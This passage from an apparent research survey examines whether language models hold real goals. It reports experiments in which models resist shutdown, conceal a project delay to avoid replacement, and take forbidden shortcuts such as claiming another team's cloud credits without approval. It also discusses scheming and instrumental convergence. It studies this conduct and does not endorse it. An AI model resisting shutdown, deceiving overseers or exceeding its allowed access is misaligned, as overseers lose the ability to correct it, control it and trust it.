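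*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) presents a more direct challenge. Zhou and Ackerman first replicated the finding about coherence in seven models, and found that a fitted ranking of outcomes predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held out from the fitting. They then asked each model to write a competition entry, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Sometimes the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking and sometimes from the bottom third. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Other language models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

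A model that wanted the outcome in the strong sense should have tried harder to get it, because the outcome was a new means to something the model already wanted. The results showed no sign of this.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
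| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The second rules out the simplest explanations for this, that the models were already writing as well as they could or that the judges could not tell good work from bad. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that a model will work for what it prefers.

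The triad of Smith and colleagues suggests that the models may instead have wanted the outcomes but not believed in the sponsor. They did not simply ignore the promise, because the quality of their work dropped when winning would fund something harmful. But developers train models to avoid assisting with harm, so the drop could be a trained reaction to alarming words. Zhou and Ackerman also mention work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and the requests they refused. So the rankings seem to affect what a model recommends or declines, but do not yet seem to work like a goal that it looks for new ways to achieve. In both Smolin and Wilder's study and Zhou and Ackerman's, instructions in the prompt strongly affected the models, and we have little evidence that the models had a further goal of their own.

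### Goal slots and goal realism

Prompts influence these models so strongly that a goal might seem to be a replaceable part. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes a picture he finds in some discussions of "schemers", AIs that pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. In this picture, a model has a "goal-achieving engine" and a separate "goal slot", and if you change the goal in the slot, the engine immediately starts pursuing the new one. This treats the belief-desire model as a description of the AI's internal parts. The slot resembles Armstrong's prescriptive utility function, so the orthogonality thesis would be trivially true of such a model.

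In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reject goal realism, their name for the view that a system's goal comes first and explains its behaviour. They are responding to an argument that training will probably produce schemers because many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour. They reply that a similar count would predict that neural networks never learn arithmetic. Almost every function that gives the right answers to 992 training problems in addition gives wrong answers elsewhere, yet networks trained on such problems do generalise. Treating goals differently, they say, requires goal realism. They defend goal reductionism, on which an AI learns many habits that different situations set off, and we talk about its goals to summarise the resulting behaviour. Interpretationists such as Dennett hold a similar view about people.

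Belrose and Pope object to goal slots partly because they would be inefficient. An engine that could serve any goal would have to keep information and skills that are useless for its present goal, in case that goal changed. A specialised network can drop these and exploit the peculiarities of its task. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separate, reusable parts, so Belrose and Pope do not expect training to produce a clean division between engine and goal.

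Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit objective inside a system need not govern its behavior. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model suggests *N* plans for an operation, a second program estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The planner's inner objective is to avoid lawsuits, but its choice depends as much on what the language model tends to suggest. If *N* is enormous, they expect the planner to find plans that exploit flaws in the estimates, such as one in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They do not expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, because the second program learned from ordinary medical plans and there is no reason it would give blackmail an especially good score.

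The example shows that we cannot infer a desire in the strong sense from a label inside the machine. It is less reassuring in general, because the planner only scores plans by their resemblance to past ones and has no model of what would happen if someone carried them out. Russell's coffee robot does have such a model, and a system that predicts the results of its actions can find a strategy unlike anything in its training.

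There is also a reply to the argument from cost. A network trained as a whole can still develop separate parts, just as natural selection shaped whole organisms that have distinct organs. A network with limited capacity may do better to learn one general search method than a separate trick for every problem. People solve a large new problem by breaking it into smaller ones and applying the same ability to each. A method that works this way has to accept a new target for each subproblem, so it needs something like a slot for targets. However, nobody has yet rigorously defined general-purpose search, and it is unclear whether current training favours it. Such a slot would also not need to hold a lasting final goal.

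Belrose and Pope add that it is a mistake to look for one exact goal behind an animal's behaviour. Fodor asked whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots, since natural selection would have favoured either aim where most black dots were flies. Belrose and Pope answer that no fact settles the matter, and that training only has to produce a system that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. But the frog will either snap at a black pellet or leave it alone, whatever we say about its aims. For an AI, a chance to prevent its own shutdown may be a similar case, one that its training never included and in which two descriptions of its aims that had always agreed would imply different actions.

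Goal reductionism does not remove the danger. An agent that gets around one obstacle after another will also get around an engineer if its habits extend that far, whether or not a slot inside it contains a goal. The convergence thesis applies to anything that functions as a desire, as it did to Bostrom's alien optimization process. But reductionism makes the thesis harder to apply. If we knew that a machine kept a fixed goal and planned for it, we could deduce that it had a reason to guard its power cable. If its persistence comes from many separate habits, it may have learned to try another website when one is down without having learned to do anything about engineers. We would have to find out by observing how it behaves after different kinds of training.

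## Training experiments: whether reinforcement learning adds instrumental goals

The belief-desire model suggests that different stages of training might supply a language model's beliefs and its desires. A model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, which requires a good picture of the world and so might supply the beliefs. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others and so might supply the desires. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) gives a reason to take the idea about desires seriously. It describes reinforcement learning as the first stage after text prediction that directly optimises behaviour against an objective, so if training produces instrumental goals such as survival, we should expect them to appear there.

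On this account, a model trained only to predict text should show few signs of instrumental goals, and those signs should increase as reinforcement learning continues. So far, there is little evidence for either prediction.

### What text prediction already supplies

A model that predicts text can write about agents with plans because people write about them a great deal. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested several versions of Qwen3 on InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios. Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval in 2025 to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. The model writes what it would do, and a second model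 judges the answer.

Hoscilowicz added a short instruction to each scenario. The instruction either encouraged the model to complete its objective without interruption or required openness and compliance with human overrides. Two Qwen3 models that had only learned to predict text gave instrumental answers 66 and 60 per cent of the time with the first version, and 24 and 25 per cent with the second. The models could therefore produce this behaviour before any reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that they wanted anything, since the instruction supplied the goal, as a user's question might for Bengio's Predictor.

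Versions with further training gave instrumental answers 72 to 82 per cent of the time with the first instruction, but 3 to 10 per cent with the second. The further training mainly made the models follow the added instruction more closely, which looks more like a desire to do what the prompt asks than a desire to survive.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect continuity between the stages. Developers often penalise a model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from the model they started with. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) concludes that such training redistributes probability among responses the original model could already give. In the standard form of the penalty, if the original model gives a response *y* the probability π<sub>0</sub>(*y*), the ideal result of training is

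π(*y*) = π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) × *e*<sup>*r*(*y*)/β</sup> / *Z*,

where *r*(*y*) is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model meets a broken tool, and finds a way round it 1 per cent of the time and gives up the other 99. If only the first response earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.2, training multiplies its odds by *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, and the model now finds a way round 60 per cent of the time. A response with a probability of zero would stay at zero.

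This does not rule out that reinforcement learning adds desires. A model that rarely got around obstacles before the training, but usually does so afterward in many different situations, may have acquired a desire.

### OLMo-3 at 16 points in its training

Alparslan and colleagues followed a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released saved versions from many points in its training. The earliest version they tested had already been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Next came direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers so that it becomes more likely to give the better one. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for instance by running its code against tests, and rewards the correct ones.

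Each version answered the same 76 InstrumentalEval prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour in question. The instrumental rate is the percentage of answers that scored at least 0.5, so one answer changes it by about 1.3 percentage points.

| Version of OLMo-3-7B-Think | Instrumental rate (%) |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0 |
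| After preference optimisation | 38.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 50, 75, 100, 125, 175 | 38.2, 40.8, 36.8, 35.5, 34.2 |
| Step 200 | 46.1 |
| Steps 275, 350, 450, 600 | 38.2, 36.8, 35.5, 31.6 |
| Steps 800, 1050, 1375 | 22.4, 18.4, 17.1 |
| Final version | 11.8 |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning did not steadily increase instrumental behaviour in this model, because the rate rose early and then fell below where it had started. Between the first version and the last, 13 answers stopped counting as instrumental and 3 began to. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of a fall at least this lopsided would be about 1 per cent. The fall is larger, from 29 instrumental answers to 9, if we start from the version that reinforcement learning began with. Most of the early rise came during preference optimisation.

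The peak at step 200 may be partly chance. The versions on either side of it scored much lower, and a second judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only about 55 per cent of the answers at that step, compared with 88 per cent for the final version. The overall fall is easier to believe, and a larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4 at the end. But the limit on answer length could still explain the fall. Alparslan and colleagues cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and reinforcement learning often makes models' reasoning longer. If later versions were cut off before they reached a plan, the rate would fall even if their plans had not changed.

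Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the reward may explain the result, because a program that checks mathematics and code gives a model little reason to gather resources or deceive anyone. If so, the effect depends on what developers reward, and reinforcement learning on long tasks in the outside world might have a different effect. Comparing sixteen versions of one model gives better evidence about what training changed than comparing finished models, which may differ in many other ways. But it leaves He and colleagues' question open for models from other developers.

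The study also cannot show that the model gained or lost a goal, as Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge. In one scenario, the model manages a three-person project and has to report on a day when someone fell ill. According to the prompt, the model's goal is to maximise productivity, and the boss will be angry about the delay and may replace the model. The prompt supplies both the goal and the belief that makes concealment useful. An answer that hides the delay shows that the model will combine the two in a written answer, but not that it would pursue the goal in other situations or would have had it without the prompt. If fewer answers mention appearing aligned for strategic reasons, the model may reason this way less often, or it may only write such reasoning down less often.

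### Tests with a real shutdown command

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, tested whether models with access to tools would resist being shut down. Each model had to solve a series of math problems, running a command to get each one. Partway through, it received a warning that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it got around the shutdown and kept working.

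In Palisade's first trials, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown (Chin 2026, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a later round with 13 models, in which o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate was 2 per cent according to Thorstad, but about 90 per cent according to Chin. Palisade also varied where in the prompt the instruction appeared, which may explain the difference.

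Palisade suggested that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding could be partly responsible, because it rewards correct final answers, which may teach models to work around obstacles. OLMo-3 had similar training and its instrumental rate fell, but that test measured what the model writes rather than what it does with tools. To test Palisade's suggestion, researchers would have to run the shutdown test on successive versions of one model.

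Even then they would need to know why a model resisted, because many combinations of belief and desire could lead to the same act. The model might want to keep running, or want the problems solved, or want to do what the user asks and believe that the user cares more about the problems than about the shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a follow-up from July 2025, helps separate these explanations. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several conditions. They counted any response other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model was trying to save its work first. The last three columns of the table below show what we would expect from each desire.

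| Condition | Gemini complied | If it wants to keep running | If it wants the problems solved | If it wants to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% | Resist | Resist | Unclear |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% | Resist | Resist | Mostly comply |
| Shutdown explicitly has priority | 100% | Resist | Resist | Comply |
| As above, and a newer model will replace it | 100% | Resist | Resist | Comply |
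| Shutdown comes after it has submitted its answers | 100% | Resist | Comply | Comply |

Only the last column fits every result. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three conditions. The final row is the most direct evidence against a desire to survive for its own sake, since the models had nothing left to finish and let themselves be switched off. Google DeepMind still allows for a mild preference for survival that clear instructions outweigh. Gemini also often considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, and a model that thinks it is playing a game may behave differently than it otherwise would.

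A commenter objected that this was still instrumental convergence. In the commenter's view, the models had seen that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, and clear instructions merely gave them a stronger reason to comply. One of the investigators replied that a model may resist because shutdown would interfere with its current task, or because training may have given it a general tendency to preserve itself. He thought the first explanation was enough to account for the results. The commenter saw no need for such a tendency, because a model that thinks harder will find that survival helps with more and more tasks.

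As the commenter says, Bostrom's thesis predicts that a model will resist shutdown to finish a task. But the tests show at most a desire that someone assigned to the model and that ended with the task. Thorstad adds that the models were not doing anything harmful when the shutdown came, and that one of the 13 models accounted for most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions.

### Whether the shortcut has to be useful

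A better sign of a desire in the strong sense is that an agent takes a step only when it expects the step to help. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests for this in seven realistic office tasks. In one, an agent has to keep a cloud service running on a tight budget, and can either ask for more money or take credits from another team without approval. Ten models attempted each task three times in each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

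The models took such shortcuts in 5.1 per cent of runs. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts. When the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 runs if the approved route worked and in 37 if it was blocked. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it in 17 of 210 runs if it helped with the task and in 1 if it did not.

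So some of these agents choose means based on what they believe will work, and many tried the approved route first, like the agent booking the flight to Lisbon. But the tasks were short and the experimenters set all the goals, so the results cannot show whether any goal would persist after its task ended. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say they recorded behaviour, not hidden goals, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

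Researchers can look for a desire that nobody assigned to a model by changing the model's beliefs and observing what it does. OpenAI's alignment blog describes training two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learns that the programs grading its code reward one style, while European law requires another. The other copy learns the reverse. If the first copy then uses the style that its graders supposedly reward, and does so much more often than the second copy uses that same style, the model seems to want high grades. No prompt asks for high grades, so this desire would be left over from training, and it would combine with new beliefs to produce new behaviour. To count as lasting, it would have to show up in many kinds of task besides choosing a style of code.

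### Whether errors point to a goal

If reinforcement learning did leave a model with an unwanted goal, its failures ought to have a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for one by giving models the same question at least 30 times and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, all of it variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

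Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. They infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

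*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's measure of incoherence is a ratio. A model that is almost never wrong can score as highly incoherent if its few errors are scattered, even though it might be very good at pursuing a goal. A model that gives the same answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent. Someone who replied on the paper's behalf agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment.

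The measure also doesn't separate beliefs from desires. A model that picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times probably has a false belief about chemistry rather than a desire to mislead anyone. A model with a firm goal but poor skills might fail differently every time. Scattered errors are evidence against the idea that one hidden goal explains a model's mistakes on these questions. But a model that wanted to survive would have no reason to get a chemistry question wrong, so its answers would not reveal that goal.
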